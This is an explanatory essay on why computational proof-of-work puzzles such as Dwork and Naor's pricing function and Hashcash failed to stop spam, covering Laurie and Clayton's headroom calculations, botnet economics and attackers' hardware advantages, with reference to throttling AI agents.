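# Why computational puzzles failed to stop spam, and what that means for limiting AI agents

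## What is a computational puzzle, and why was it expected to stop spam?

A computational puzzle, or proof of work, is a problem that takes substantial computing to solve and almost none to check. A mail program or a website can require a solution before it accepts a message or a request. Solving one puzzle takes perhaps a few seconds of computer time, which hardly anyone would notice, but sending a million messages would take a million times as much. The computer scientists Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor proposed the idea in 1992 as a remedy for junk email. The British cryptographer Adam Back, who had not heard of their work, released Hashcash, a program based on the same idea, in 1997. Email users and providers never adopted puzzles widely. The same kind of puzzle later became part of the digital currency Bitcoin. Website operators now use puzzles against denial-of-service attacks (attempts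 to make a service unusable by exhausting its resources) and against programs that copy whole sites to supply AI companies with text.

### Why spam pays

Sending an email costs almost nothing, while reading or deleting it takes the recipient a few seconds. *Spamalytics* (Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues, 2008) puts the cost of reaching a thousand people by direct mail at $250 to $1,000, with an average response rate of 2.15 percent, so advertisers who use the post have to choose recipients carefully. Spam delivery sold for a little under $80 per million messages, about 3,000 times cheaper per recipient than even the low estimate for direct mail. At that price, spammers have no reason to be selective, and they earn more by sending more messages.

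Kanich and colleagues also measured how few responses a spam campaign gets. They infiltrated Storm, a botnet (a group of compromised computers controlled by someone other than their owners), and altered some of its outgoing spam so that the links led to harmless copies of the advertised sites. Over 26 days, almost 350 million advertisements for an online pharmacy produced 28 attempted purchases, worth $2,731.88 in all. That is about one sale per 12 million emails, and roughly $8 of revenue per million. The researchers called this a single data point and warned others against carrying the rate over to other campaigns. But suppose it is roughly typical. Then an extra cost of a thousandth of a cent per message, or $10 per million, would exceed everything the campaign brought in. (The retail price of delivery was already higher than that. Kanich and colleagues suspected that Storm's owners were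 advertising on their own account, and so were not paying it.)

Rao and Reiley (2012) estimated in *The Economics of Spam* that spam cost American firms and consumers almost $20 billion a year, while spammers and the merchants they advertised took in about $200 million worldwide. Spam earns so little per message, and does so much damage, that it looks like an easy target for a small charge. The difficulty is applying that charge to everyone's email without making email less useful.

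### Dwork and Naor's pricing function

In *Pricing via Processing or Combatting Junk Mail*, Dwork and Naor (1992) begin with one of them returning from a brief vacation to 241 messages. They consider the two usual ways of limiting access to a resource, legislation and fees. Legislation is difficult because someone has to define junk mail. Fees would apply even to notes between friends, so people would use email less than they should. Dwork and Naor instead propose requiring senders to spend computing time, in amounts ordinary users would barely notice.

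Their proposal requires the sender's computer to evaluate what they called a pricing function. The function must be moderately hard to compute but easy to check, and computing a thousand answers must take about a thousand times as much work as computing one. For example, they suggested ten seconds to find an answer and a hundredth of a second to check it, with an adjustable parameter to widen or narrow the gap.

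The simplest of Dwork and Naor's three candidates is finding a square root modulo a prime number. Arithmetic modulo 23 keeps only the remainder after division by 23. The square of 6 is 36, which leaves a remainder of 13, so 6 is a square root of 13 modulo 23. Anyone who receives the 6 can check it with one multiplication. Finding the 6 takes more work, and they knew of no method that needed fewer than about a thousand multiplications for a prime 1,024 bits long.

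In the email scheme, the sender's program feeds the message, the time and the destination into the function and sends the answer with the message. The recipient's program checks the answer and discards the message if the check fails or the time is far off. Because the destination is part of the input, a message to a thousand people needs a thousand separate computations.

Requiring computation for each message also deters bulk mail that people want, such as a call for papers for a conference. Dwork and Naor therefore proposed puzzles with a secret shortcut. Their other two candidates are digital signature schemes, one deliberately weakened and one that cryptographers had already broken. An ordinary sender has to forge a signature, while anyone who holds the private key can sign with very little computation. A central "pricing authority", which all users agree to obey, would choose the function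 and share the key with trusted agents. A conference organiser would pay one of these agents a fee to produce the answers with the key. Since the fee existed only to deter junk, it could go to the recipients. Each user could also keep a list of frequent correspondents whose mail needed no computation. The 1992 design therefore still used money and a central institution, though only for mass mailings.

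### How a Hashcash stamp works

Back's program did not need the institution. It used a hash function instead of signatures, and he published it in March 1997 on the cypherpunks mailing list, whose members wanted to protect privacy with cryptography.

A hash function turns a text of any length into a string of bits of fixed length. Hashcash uses SHA-1, whose output is 160 bits long. The same text always gives the same output, but changing a single character gives an output that looks unrelated. For the purposes of the puzzle, each output bit behaves like the toss of a fair coin. Someone who wants an output of a particular form has no better method than trying one input after another.

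A stamp is a puzzle solution attached to one email for one recipient. The manual for Debian's *hashcash*, the version of Back's program that comes with the Debian operating system, gives this specimen:

`1:24:040806:foo::511801694b4cd6b0:1e7297a`

The fields, separated by colons, are the format version (1), the claimed difficulty (24 bits), the date (6 August 2004), the recipient (here "foo", but normally an email address), an empty slot for extensions, a random string, and a counter. The random string keeps two people who write to the same address on the same day from producing the same stamp. At the default difficulty of 20 bits, the procedure works as follows.

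1. The sender's program fills in every field except the counter.
2. It adds a value for the counter and computes the hash of the whole line.
3. If the first 20 bits of the hash are not all zeros, it changes the counter and hashes again, and keeps going until they are.
4. It puts the successful line into the header of the email, the part that carries the addresses and the subject.
5. The recipient's program checks that the address is the right one and that the date falls within the last 28 days, with some tolerance for wrong clocks. It then hashes the line once and counts the zeros.
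6. It looks the stamp up in a record of spent stamps. If the stamp is there, somebody is trying to use it twice, and the program rejects it. Otherwise the program adds it to the record, where it has to stay only until it expires.

A 20-bit stamp takes about a million tries on average, because the first 20 bits of its hash must all be zero. Each bit has a 1/2 chance of being zero, so the chance that all 20 are zero is 1/2^20, or one in 1,048,576. Call this chance p and the average number of tries N. The first try uses one hash, and with probability 1 − p it fails and the sender still needs N more tries on average. So N = 1 + (1 − p)N, which gives N = 1/p. For k leading zeros the average is 2^k tries, so every extra bit doubles the work. Checking a stamp takes one hash at any difficulty. According to the Debian manual, a 24-bit stamp takes 25 seconds on average on a 3 GHz Pentium 4, a desktop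 processor of the early 2000s. A 20-bit stamp should then take about 1.6 seconds and a 28-bit stamp nearly seven minutes.

These are averages, and single stamps vary a lot. About one in ten will take less than a tenth of the average time, and one in twenty will take more than three times the average. This variation can annoy a person waiting for one email to go out, but it makes no difference to a spammer, because the total time for a million stamps is almost exactly a million times the average.

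The first version worked slightly differently. In Back (1997), *[ANNOUNCE] hash cash postage implementation*, the sender had to match the opening bits of another hash, computed from the date and the recipient's name. Back's worked example requires 17 matching bits, which should take 131,072 tries on average. His machine found a match after 57,450 tries, and by chance the match extended to 20 bits. In *Hashcash*, Back (2002) credits the programmers Hal Finney and Thomas Boschloo with each pointing out that a target of all zeros would be just as fair and would halve the computation needed for checking.

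When Back finally read Dwork and Naor's paper, he found the two approaches very similar. The differences he listed in Back (1998), *hashcash / Dwork-Naor paper*, come from the underlying mathematics. Dwork and Naor's functions are slower to check, but they allow a third party to sell cheap tokens to bulk mailers. Back was not sure he wanted bulk mailers to have them, since he regarded many of the conference announcements he received as spam. Plain Hashcash has no secret key that would let its holder make tokens with less computation, so nobody has to be trusted with one.

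### What the idea assumes

By 2003, supporters of puzzles were calculating how much they could reduce spam. In *On Memory-Bound Functions for Fighting Spam*, Dwork, Goldberg and Naor (2003) consider requiring ten seconds of computing per message. A day has 86,400 seconds, so a machine that had been sending hundreds of thousands of spams a day could send only about eight thousand. Spammers would need 250,000 to 375,000 machines to send the two to three billion spams then going out daily. The trade magazine eWeek calculated that a single mailing of a million messages would take more than 115 days on one processor, whereas the existing cost was "between trivial and nothing".

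Back had been bolder in 1997, when he expected a filter that bounced all mail without a 20-bit stamp (or a one-cent electronic payment) to put spammers "out of business overnight". That looks optimistic even on the numbers above, since one Pentium 4 could produce a million such stamps in about 18 days at 1.6 seconds each. Dwork and colleagues expected the difficulty to rise as computers got faster, and how high it would have to go became the main dispute about the scheme. At any difficulty, the argument depends on three assumptions.

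The puzzle scheme assumes that spammers need to send many messages. The Storm figures strongly support this for advertising, since a sender who makes one sale in 12 million messages would lose any profit if messages stopped being nearly free. The assumption is weaker for a fraudster who writes to a few well-chosen victims and hopes for thousands of dollars from each, because ten seconds of computing would not deter them.

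The work must also take about the same time on everyone's computer. Abadi, Burrows and colleagues warned early on, in *Moderately Hard, Memory-bound Functions*, that because computers differ so much in speed, a puzzle might be ineffective against abusers with high-end systems and still be prohibitively slow for honest users with old ones. They designed puzzles limited by the speed of memory, which varies less between machines than the speed of processors. Dwork and colleagues tested a puzzle of this type on a 233 MHz set-top box and a 3.06 GHz workstation. The workstation's clock ran 13 times faster, but it solved the puzzle only about four times faster. Such puzzles narrow the gap between rich and poor senders, but they don't deter a spammer who, like the operators of Storm, uses other people's computers and pays for none of the work.

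The scheme also depends on honest users sending little mail, at least to strangers. Brad Templeton, an internet entrepreneur who wrote about the idea under the name "CPU stamp", thought 20 seconds of computation would be no great burden if it applied only to the first email one person sends to another. Mailing lists are an exception, since a legitimate list may send as much mail as a spammer. Dwork and Naor's scheme included the paid shortcut for such cases. Hashcash has no such shortcut, so a list must either do the work or rely on its subscribers to exempt it.

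### Why computing and not money

If the aim is to make each message cost something, a payment of a fraction of a cent looks more direct. Back's objections were mostly practical. Digicash, the electronic money of the time, required people to fill in forms and open an account, and few had done so. It also hid the identity of the payer but not of the payee. A hash stamp needed no account and no bank, only some idle time on a computer the sender already owned. He liked the politics of it too, because someone short of money could "duke it out with millionaires" on equal terms. (This depends on the assumption that work costs everyone the same, and a millionaire can buy more computers.)

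Stamps also fitted the way email already worked. Dwork and colleagues stressed that the sender's program could compute the proof in the background and then send the message, without contacting a third-party server or waiting for a reply. The recipient's program could check the proof on its own.

The scheme also didn't require anyone to prove who they were, because a stamp shows only that some computer did some work for this recipient, not whose computer it was. Back cared about this because he wanted to protect anonymous remailers, which forward mail with the sender's name removed. He feared that politicians would otherwise respond to spam with new laws or "Internet Drivers Licenses", as he wrote in *hashcash spam prevention & firewalls* (1997).

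Puzzles waste the computing used to solve them, whereas a fee paid by the sender would go to someone. Dwork and Naor acknowledged this in 1992 and hoped that someone would find a pricing function whose evaluation did something useful besides deterring junk mail.

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools such as a web browser. *Proof-of-Agentness* (Xu and Li, 2026) describes how an agent interprets a user's instructions and chooses its actions from what it observes, so it can take many steps toward a goal with little human direction. *Throttling Web Agents Using Reasoning Gates* (Kumar, Roh and colleagues, 2025) says that agents use the internet at "far greater speed, scale, and complexity". The prospect of one operator flooding a service through thousands of agents has revived the old proposal to require a small amount of computation for every request.

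## How hard would an email puzzle have to be?

In 2004 the programmer Ben Laurie was considering a proof-of-work scheme against spam and wanted to know how large the proof should be. Richard Clayton, a security researcher at the University of Cambridge, told him the scheme wouldn't work. They then did the calculation with the best data they could find and came to the same conclusion, as Clayton recounts in *3. Proof-of-work analysis* (2004). They published *"Proof-of-Work" Proves Not to Work* in May and a corrected version 0.2 in September (Laurie and Clayton, 2004).

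A puzzle that takes C seconds limits a computer running day and night to 86,400/C emails a day. The limit has to be low enough to stop most spam and high enough for honest users to send everything they send now. Laurie and Clayton calculated how many emails a day a puzzle could allow a spammer's machine while still stopping most spam, and divided that by the number an average legitimate machine sends to get what they called "headroom". With headroom of 1, the average user's computer would have to solve puzzles around the clock. They would have liked headroom of many thousands, but their two methods gave 8 and 4.

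### What an average machine sends

The calculation starts from two industry estimates for mid-2004. Radicati, a market research firm, put worldwide traffic at 72.4 billion emails a day, and Brightmail, which sold spam filters, put the share of spam at 65 percent. That makes about 47 billion spam emails and 25 billion legitimate ones a day. Because computers solve the puzzles, Laurie and Clayton divided the legitimate mail by the number of machines on the internet, roughly 260 million, and got about 100 emails per machine per day.

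They thought 100 was probably too high, because the survey behind the 260 million figure missed computers not directly connected to the internet. Such an undercount would make puzzles look worse than they are. If there were twice as many machines, each would send half as much legitimate mail, and the headroom would double.

Mailing lists needed separate treatment. Someone who writes to a discussion list sends one email to the list's server, which sends a copy to every subscriber. If the server had to spend 346 seconds on a puzzle for each copy, the longer of the two times that Laurie and Clayton eventually reached, a single message to 5,000 subscribers would occupy one computer for 20 days. They therefore assumed that the sender solves one puzzle to reach the list, and that subscribers accept the list's emails without a puzzle. They acknowledged that subscribers to a one-way list, such as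 a cinema's weekly programme, might not realise they had to arrange this.

To estimate how much mail the exemption would cover, they examined incoming mail at a British internet provider with 200,000 customers. They treated any sender who had written to more than about ten customers as a mailing list, and these senders accounted for about 40 percent of the mail that was not spam. The measure is rough, because a shop that sends individual receipts to a dozen customers counts as a mailing list even though it would still have to solve the puzzles. Excluding this mail leaves about 60 emails per machine per day. Without the exemption, the two headroom figures would be about 5 and 2.5.

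### If spammers pay for their computers

A spammer who buys computers pays about $500 for each, or 50 cents a day if a computer lasts a thousand days. Electricity adds 25 cents and a share of an internet connection adds up to 25 more, so each machine costs about $1 a day. Laurie and Clayton also allowed the spammer a wage of $100 a day, which adds $1 for each of 100 machines. Each machine therefore has to bring in $2 a day.

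At the going rate of 0.005 cents per email, a machine has to send 40,000 emails a day to earn $2. A puzzle that took 2.2 seconds would limit it to that number, and hardly anyone would mind the wait. But puzzles would push the going rate up, since spammers who could send fewer emails would try to charge more for each one. A survey of spammers' prices by Goodman and Rounthwaite showed that they had once charged as much as 0.1 cents per email. At that price, a machine earns $2 from only 2,000 emails, so the puzzle has to take 86,400/2,000 = 43.2 seconds.

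Whether advertisers would pay 0.1 cents per email depends on how many recipients buy. Laurie and Clayton assumed a response rate of 0.003 percent, or one sale per 33,000 emails, so an advertiser would need a profit of at least $33.33 on each sale. Some advertisers made more than that. A mortgage lead was worth $50 and a mobile phone sale about $85, and some companies sold fake medicines for $59.95 that cost $2.50 to make. Laurie and Clayton therefore treated a return to 0.1 cents as realistic and 2,000 emails a day as the limit.

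The headroom is then 2,000/60, or 33. But spammers would buy computers that solve puzzles quickly, while other people would use the computers they already had. Even the best puzzles available, the memory-bound ones of Dwork and colleagues, took about four times as long on a poor machine as on a good one. If the spammer's machine takes 43.2 seconds, the slow one takes almost three minutes and can send only 500 emails a day, which reduces the headroom to 8. Ordinary hash puzzles would be worse. Laurie and Clayton note that work taking 10 seconds on a 3 GHz Pentium could take an hour or more on a Palm Pilot, a handheld computer of the time.

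This result depends on the spammer's wage. A spammer who only wants to cover running costs breaks even at 1,000 emails a day instead of 2,000. Stopping them takes a puzzle twice as hard, which leaves headroom of only about 4.

### The error in the first version

Laurie and Clayton's first version, dated 3 May 2004, uses different numbers in the economic calculation and contains an arithmetic mistake. It states that an advertiser would need a profit of at least $4.35 per sale at a response rate of 0.0023 percent and a price of 0.1 cents per email. The correct figure is $43.48. Ted Wobber of Microsoft Research, who had helped design the memory-bound puzzles, found the error. Back (2004) reported in *Reusable hashcash for spam prevention* that the correction made the result ten times more favourable to Hashcash as an economic defence. He also quoted Clayton as saying that it did not affect the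 analysis of stolen machines.

The mistake did not affect the limit on emails, though. It only made 0.1 cents look like a price nearly any advertiser could afford, when only sellers of high-margin goods could. Laurie and Clayton kept the price, but their limit rose from 1,750 to 2,000 because they added the cost of an internet connection, and the average for legitimate mail fell because they used newer estimates.

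| | First version (May 2004) | Version 0.2 (September 2004) |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimate emails per machine per day | 75 | 60 |
| Running cost per machine per day, without wage | 75 cents | 100 cents |
| Economic limit, emails per day | 1,750 | 2,000 |
| Economic puzzle time | 50 seconds | 43.2 seconds |
| Profit per sale needed at 0.1 cents per email | $4.35 (should be $43.48) | $33.33 |
| Stolen-machine limit, emails per day | 250 | 250 |

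People kept citing the old numbers. In Sherman (2005), *Generating hashcash for outgoing mail*, a mail administrator quoted the first version in February 2005 and said he was convinced that Hashcash was pointless. Laurie himself still linked to it in 2009, in *Proof of Work -> atmospheric carbon*, a discussion of the electricity that puzzles waste.

### If spammers steal their computers

Laurie and Clayton thought it more realistic to assume that spammers would use other people's computers than that they would buy their own. Many mail servers already refused traffic from spammers' own machines, so spammers relayed their messages through other people's. On a typical day in June 2004, one public blocklist listed 2.6 million open proxies, which are misconfigured machines that pass on traffic for strangers. Viruses had also begun to give their creators remote control of infected computers. The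 MyDoom virus had infected one in 85 of the British provider's customers, and the same rate worldwide would mean three million infected machines.

A spammer could attract less attention by using such machines to solve puzzles than by using them to send mail. Recipients and internet providers notice a computer that sends thousands of messages, but a computer that only solves puzzles and sends back the answers produces almost no traffic. If the program yielded the processor whenever the owner wanted it, the owner wouldn't notice either.

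The calculation assumes that spammers control a million machines and send everything through them. To maintain their June 2004 volume, each machine would have to send 47,000 emails a day. Compromised machines at the British provider were sending an average of 21,000 a day, so 47,000 is feasible.

Laurie and Clayton aimed to reduce spam to 1 percent of legitimate mail. The best filters already reduced it to 6 percent, and they thought rebuilding the whole email system should do better. One percent of 25 billion is 250 million spams a day, or 250 for each stolen machine, so the puzzle has to take 86,400/250 = 346 seconds. The headroom is 250/60, about 4. This time there is no need to divide by four for speed, because spammers would capture slow machines along with fast ones.

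At 346 seconds per email, an average machine would need almost six hours of computing for its 60 daily emails. The result depends heavily on how much spam is allowed. If spam may amount to 6 percent of legitimate mail, as with the filters, the limit is 1,500 emails a day, a headroom of 25 times the average user's volume. If it may amount to only one in a thousand, which Laurie and Clayton also considered, the limit is 25 a day, and the average user could send less than half of their mail.

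### What the limits would have done to 50,000 customers

Headroom of 4 would be enough if nobody sent more than four times the average. To see how many people send more than that, Laurie and Clayton examined one weekday's logs for about 50,000 customers who sent mail through the servers of the British provider Demon Internet. They left out one customer whose machine a spammer was exploiting, four with a virus, and 145 whose misconfigured software was sending email in endless loops. More than nine in ten of the rest sent less than the worldwide average, but a few sent far more.

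Of these customers, 1.56 percent (about 780 people or firms) sent more than 250 emails that day, so the puzzle from the stolen-machine calculation would have stopped some of their mail. In another count, 0.62 percent (about 310 customers) sent more than 480 emails, or eight times the average. That threshold corresponds to the economic limit for someone with a slow computer. The share who sent more than 2,000 must be much smaller than 0.62 percent, since the first version found only 0.13 percent above 1,750.

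Hourly limits would have affected far more people. Many people switch on a computer, write their emails within an hour or so, and switch it off again, but the daily percentages assume that an honest user's computer can solve puzzles for 24 hours, as a spammer's can. A limit of 250 emails a day allows about 11 an hour, and 13 percent of users exceeded that in an hour when they were active. Someone who writes 20 emails in an hour would have to leave the computer running for almost two hours before the last one went out.

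For the economic limit, 5 percent of users exceeded the hourly rate. Laurie and Clayton give that rate as 83 emails an hour, which is 2,000 divided by 24. That can't be right, because the first version found only 1 percent of users above 73 an hour. The 5 percent presumably belongs to a rate of 20 an hour, or 480 a day, as with the 0.62 percent.

The hourly figures are larger, but exceeding the hourly limit harms each customer less because it only delays some of their mail. A customer over the daily limit cannot send all their mail however long they wait. Both sets of figures come from one provider on one day. The logs would not include firms that ran their own mail servers and delivered directly, so the sample probably misses some of the heaviest senders. On the other hand, some customers over the limits will have been running mailing lists, which would not have needed puzzles.

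### How many people buy from spam?

Laurie and Clayton based their estimate of a 0.003 percent response rate, which they called tentative, on newspaper reports. The *Wall Street Journal* reported rates of 0.013 and 0.0023 percent in 2002. The *New York Times* reported 0.0127 percent in 2003 for decks of "Iraqi Most Wanted" playing cards, four times the rate for products such as printer ink.

Four years later, Kanich and colleagues measured the rate by altering spam that the Storm botnet was already sending. Of 347.6 million pharmacy emails, 28 led to an attempted purchase. That is 0.0000081 percent, about 1/370 of the sales rate Laurie and Clayton assumed. The emails also led to 10,522 visits to the advertised site, and this rate of 0.00303 percent matches the assumed sales rate almost exactly, but only by coincidence.

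At one sale per 12.4 million emails, an advertiser who paid 0.1 cents per email would spend about $12,400 to get one order worth about $98. Nobody would pay that, so the price could not return to 0.1 cents for this kind of product. Each email brought in less than a thousandth of a cent, so a spammer who needed $2 a day from each machine would have to send about 250,000 emails a day from it. A puzzle that took a third of a second would be enough to prevent that. Even after the division by four for slow computers, the headroom is about 1,000 instead of 8.

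The economic argument against puzzles more or less fails for pharmacy spam sent from machines that the spammer pays for. But the Storm rate comes from a single campaign, and others have done far better. Kanich and colleagues mention the "Buffalo Spammer", Howard Carmack, who reportedly made about one sale for every 2,800 of the ten million emails he sent for an herbal stimulant. That is over 4,000 times the Storm rate, so Carmack could have stayed in business despite an easy puzzle that stopped the pharmacy.

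The Storm rate also reflects the filters of 2008. Mail servers accepted only about 24 percent of the pharmacy emails, and filters then put many of those into junk folders. If people replaced filters with puzzles, a larger share of spam would lead to sales. Counting only the accepted emails gives one sale per three million, still about 90 times lower than the assumed rate.

The stolen-machine calculation doesn't use a response rate, so its headroom stays at 4. But botnet owners would earn little under that limit. At Storm's revenue per message, 250 million emails a day would bring in about $2,000, shared among the botnet owners who control a million infected computers. Whether they would bother depends on the cost of keeping those computers infected, which Laurie and Clayton treated as zero.

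### How many computers can spammers steal?

Back objected to this point in *will spammers early adopt hashcash* (2004), arguing that nobody knew the true cost of keeping control of many machines. He thought it was surely lower than it should be, but that spammers had to replace some machines as owners installed antivirus software, providers cut off infected customers, and blocklists added their addresses.

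Eric Johansson, who was developing CAMRAM, an anti-spam system that used Hashcash, did similar calculations and found that in the worst case spammers "would almost have enough horsepower" to make the stamps they needed. But his sources disagreed about the number of stolen machines by a factor of ten or more, as he complained in a message that McKay (2004) forwarded in *Reusable hashcash for spam prevention*.

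The security specialist Adam Shostack asked Back how much computation a stamp would have to require if spammers had 10,000, 100,000 or a million machines. Laurie (2004), in *will spammers early adopt hashcash*, replied with a link to the paper, and Shostack then said he no longer believed Hashcash was substantially useful. The paper works out only the case of a million machines, but the same arithmetic gives the others. The goal in each row is again to limit spam to 1 percent of legitimate mail.

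| Stolen machines | Emails allowed per machine per day | Puzzle time | Headroom |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 25,000 | 3.5 seconds | 417 |
| 100,000 | 2,500 | 35 seconds | 42 |
| 1 million | 250 | 346 seconds | 4 |
| 3 million | 83 | 17 minutes | 1.4 |

Shostack gave up on the idea because of the third row. In the second row, puzzles would be annoying but perhaps tolerable. The first row is hard to believe, since 10,000 machines would each have had to send almost five million emails a day to produce the spam of 2004.

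Later evidence fits something near the third row. For *The Underground Economy of Spam* (2011), Stone-Gross, Holz and colleagues gained access to 13 of the servers that controlled Cutwail, one of the largest spam botnets. In August 2010 about 121,000 infected machines came online on an average day, and over roughly four weeks they delivered 87.7 billion emails. That is about 27,000 emails per machine per day, between the 21,000 that Laurie and Clayton observed and the 47,000 that they assumed. The total number of machines sending spam was higher, because Cutwail was one of several botnets and the researchers had reached only half to two-thirds of its active servers. A blocklist that Kanich and colleagues monitored in 2008 held four to six million addresses that had sent spam. This overstates the number of machines, because many computers change address, but a million does not seem too high.

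Stone-Gross and colleagues cite an estimate that botnets sent about 88 percent of spam in 2010, which supports Laurie and Clayton's decision to treat the use of stolen machines as the realistic case. Cutwail's records also support one of Back's points about turnover, since about three-quarters of its machines were on blocklists within six hours of coming online. But a blocked machine could still solve puzzles for machines not yet blocked, because a stamp does not depend on which computer made it.

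Back also argued that Hashcash would slow down every compromised machine, however many there were. By his figures, a fast computer in 2004 needed half a second to make a 20-bit stamp, while a home internet connection could carry 25 separate messages a second, or 700 if the spammer addressed each message to many people at once. Stamps would therefore cut a machine's output by a factor of 10 to 100, and sometimes 350. But the compromised machines in the British logs sent far less email than a home connection could carry. At half a second each, a computer can make 172,800 stamps a day, so a machine that runs all day and sends 21,000 or even 47,000 emails would not slow down at all. A stamp would have to be several times harder than a 20-bit stamp to have any effect on these machines.

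### Should every email carry a puzzle?

Back's main objection was that Laurie and Clayton had analysed the wrong scheme. CAMRAM required a puzzle only for the first email to a new correspondent. In his reply in *3. Proof-of-work analysis*, Back (2004) presumed that much email passes between people who already know each other, although he had no hard statistics. If so, the puzzle could be much harder, because users would rarely need to solve one. He thought users would hardly notice a 15-second puzzle but would notice a 15-minute one.

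Laurie (2004), replying in the same discussion, did not really dispute this. He said that he and Clayton had wanted to find out whether "pure proof-of-work" helped, and that other approaches might well change the calculation but would also "introduce lots of complications". He promised to make the point clearer, and he and Clayton did. The first version concludes that proof of work "will not be a solution to the problem of spam", but version 0.2 concludes only that "an uncomplicated scheme", with a puzzle on every email, is not viable.

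Under CAMRAM's approach, if one email in ten were an introduction, the average machine would need six stamps a day instead of 60, and the headroom would rise from 4 to about 40. For the headroom to reach a thousand, only about one email in 240 could be an introduction. The exemption also has to be hard to abuse. Back pointed out that if mail programs automatically exempted anyone who had once solved a puzzle, a spammer could solve one per victim and then keep writing without solving another. He wanted the recipient to do something, such as reply, before the sender was exempted.

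Requiring a puzzle only when a sender first emails someone helps least with the customers who were over the limits. Clayton suspected that these heavy senders had few regular correspondents, since they were shops acknowledging orders, hospitals confirming appointments and services relaying faxes. Back conceded that online shops "present a problem for the whole approach". He suggested that they buy more servers and pass the cost on to their customers.

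That suggestion is reasonable for some senders. By Laurie and Clayton's own figures, a machine costs $1 a day and can make 250 stamps a day, so a stamp costs 0.4 cents. A shop that confirms 10,000 orders a day would need 40 machines at $40 a day, which is little compared with the value of the orders. Jonathan Morton (2004), another participant in *3. Proof-of-work analysis*, made the same argument in general terms. The argument is weaker for a free webmail service, or for a university where thousands of students share a few machines. In a later message in the same exchange, Clayton (2004) called it implausible that a central cluster could do the work for 10,000 legitimate users.

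### How much less spam would count as success?

Morton would have accepted a much shorter puzzle than Laurie and Clayton wanted, because he thought users would put up with a minute of computing at most. Clayton replied that with a one-minute puzzle, spammers using stolen machines could still send about 5 percent of their current volume, so users would see no more improvement than filters already gave them. Spammers who bought their computers would have to charge about 0.1 cents per email, which plenty of advertisers could pay. Clayton thought the puzzle would have to take an hour or so to have a real effect.

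Morton replied to Clayton (2004) that a reduction to 5 percent was well worth having. He wanted to keep the problem from getting worse, and he accused Clayton of demanding that puzzles "virtually eliminate the problem single-handed". Back (2004) added in the same exchange that one could write a similar negative proof for blacklists, keyword filters and almost every other anti-spam method, since none of them worked alone.

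The dispute was partly about whether puzzles would replace filters or supplement them. If puzzles cut spam to a twentieth and filters still caught the same share of what remained, users would see a twentieth of the spam that had been reaching them, a large improvement. Clayton's comparison with filters makes sense only if people have to choose between the two. But Laurie and Clayton had a reason to set a high standard, because a universal scheme would require changes to mail software everywhere, and a spammer with twenty times as many stolen machines would be back at the old volume.

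Clayton (2018) later described the problem, in *Proof of Work is the worst way to do a BlockChain*, as telling good senders from bad ones. He wrote that work light enough for honest people makes little difference to spammers, because "the bad guys have more computers than the good guys". This is true of individual senders, since a spammer may have thousands of machines and an honest user usually has one. As a claim about the two groups' totals, it contradicts his own figures, in which spammers hold one machine in 260. He also mentioned an argument by Camp and Liu that puzzles could work if recipients demanded them only from strangers, but said nobody had ever implemented the idea.

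## How much cheaper are puzzles for attackers than for ordinary users?

An attacker's hardware advantage is how many times faster or more cheaply their equipment and software solve a puzzle than an ordinary user's. Laurie and Clayton's factor of four between a spammer's computer and an honest user's slow one was optimistic, because it applies only to memory-bound puzzles. For a plain hash puzzle such as Hashcash, the advantage can reach the hundreds or more. Spammers who steal computers have a different advantage, because someone else pays for the machine and the electricity.

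### Why hash puzzles favour specialists

Each try at a hash puzzle is independent of the others, so a thousand processors can test a thousand counter values at once and finish about a thousand times sooner. The work is also repetitive and needs almost no memory. Ordinary processors devote much of their circuitry to running one complicated program quickly, which doesn't help here. A graphics processor has hundreds or thousands of simpler units that carry out the same instruction on different numbers. A custom chip can leave out everything except the circuits for one hash function.

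Bitcoin pays people for solving hash puzzles, so manufacturers have had good reason to build custom chips for the task. *Constructing an Adversary Solver for Equihash* (Bai, Gao and colleagues, 2019) compares three kinds of hardware on Bitcoin's hash function, SHA-256. A desktop processor makes 24 million tries a second on 100 watts, a graphics card 150 million on 300 watts, and a machine with custom chips 18 trillion on 1,620 watts. The custom machine is 750,000 times as fast as the processor and makes about 46,000 times as many tries with the same electricity. A 2025 model listed in Hashrate Index's *Bitmain Antminer S23 Hydro* is more than nine times as energy-efficient as that custom machine.

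These machines can't make Hashcash stamps, because Hashcash uses a different function, SHA-1. Graphics cards can compute both functions. According to drand's *How many RTX 5090 do you need to find a SHA-1 collision* (2025), a server with eight high-end gaming cards makes about 408 billion SHA-1 tries a second and rents for $3 to $5.50 an hour. At that rate, it can make about 1.4 billion 20-bit stamps an hour, so a million stamps cost less than half a cent.

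To cost a spammer with a rented server $10 per million messages, slightly more than the Storm pharmacy campaign earned, a stamp would need about 32 leading zeros, or 4.3 billion tries. The desktop processor in Bai and colleagues' comparison would need about three minutes for each one. (That processor dates from 2011, and a new one would be several times faster.)

Expensive AI hardware gives no further advantage. Tom's Hardware's *Tests show $30,000 AI GPUs are terrible password crackers* reports that a gaming card outperformed AI processors from Nvidia and AMD at password cracking, which, like solving these puzzles, consists of repeated hashing.

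### One graphics card against a server

Designers of puzzles against denial-of-service attacks had assumed that high-end machines were about 40 times as fast as low-end ones, and argued that puzzles could tolerate that gap. In 2011, Green, Juen and colleagues reported a more than 600-fold gap in *Reconstructing Hash Reversal based Proof of Work Schemes*. They ran Hashcash on an Nvidia GeForce 9800 GX2 graphics card and an Intel Core 2 Q9300 desktop processor. A 27-bit puzzle took the processor ten minutes on average and the card less than five seconds.

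If a spammer's card solved puzzles 600 times as fast as an ordinary user's computer and cost nothing extra, puzzles would have to be 600 times harder to hold the spammer to Laurie and Clayton's economic limit of 2,000 emails a day. An ordinary user could then send about three emails a day.

But the 600-fold gap partly reflects slow software on the processor. Solving a 27-bit puzzle in ten minutes takes about 224,000 tries a second, whereas a Pentium 4 managed almost a million in the 2003 tests by Dwork and colleagues. At that speed, the gap would have been about 140-fold. In Bai and colleagues' comparison, which uses well-written code on both sides, the graphics card is only about six times as fast as the processor. Still, attackers have a strong incentive to optimise their code, while honest users run whatever comes with their mail program. The problem is worse when the code comes with a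 web page.

Green and colleagues then simulated a server that could handle roughly 100 requests a second, with 15 legitimate clients and up to five attackers. They tried several ways of setting the puzzles' difficulty.

With fixed difficulty, each puzzle took an ordinary processor either 0.05 or 0.2 seconds to solve. This worked against attackers who also had ordinary processors. The server answered 75 to 85 percent of legitimate clients' requests with the easier puzzle and all of them with the harder one, although clients had time to make fewer requests with the harder puzzle. But when a single attacker used a graphics card, it solved more than 750 puzzles every five seconds, about one and a half times what the server could handle, and the server answered almost no legitimate requests.

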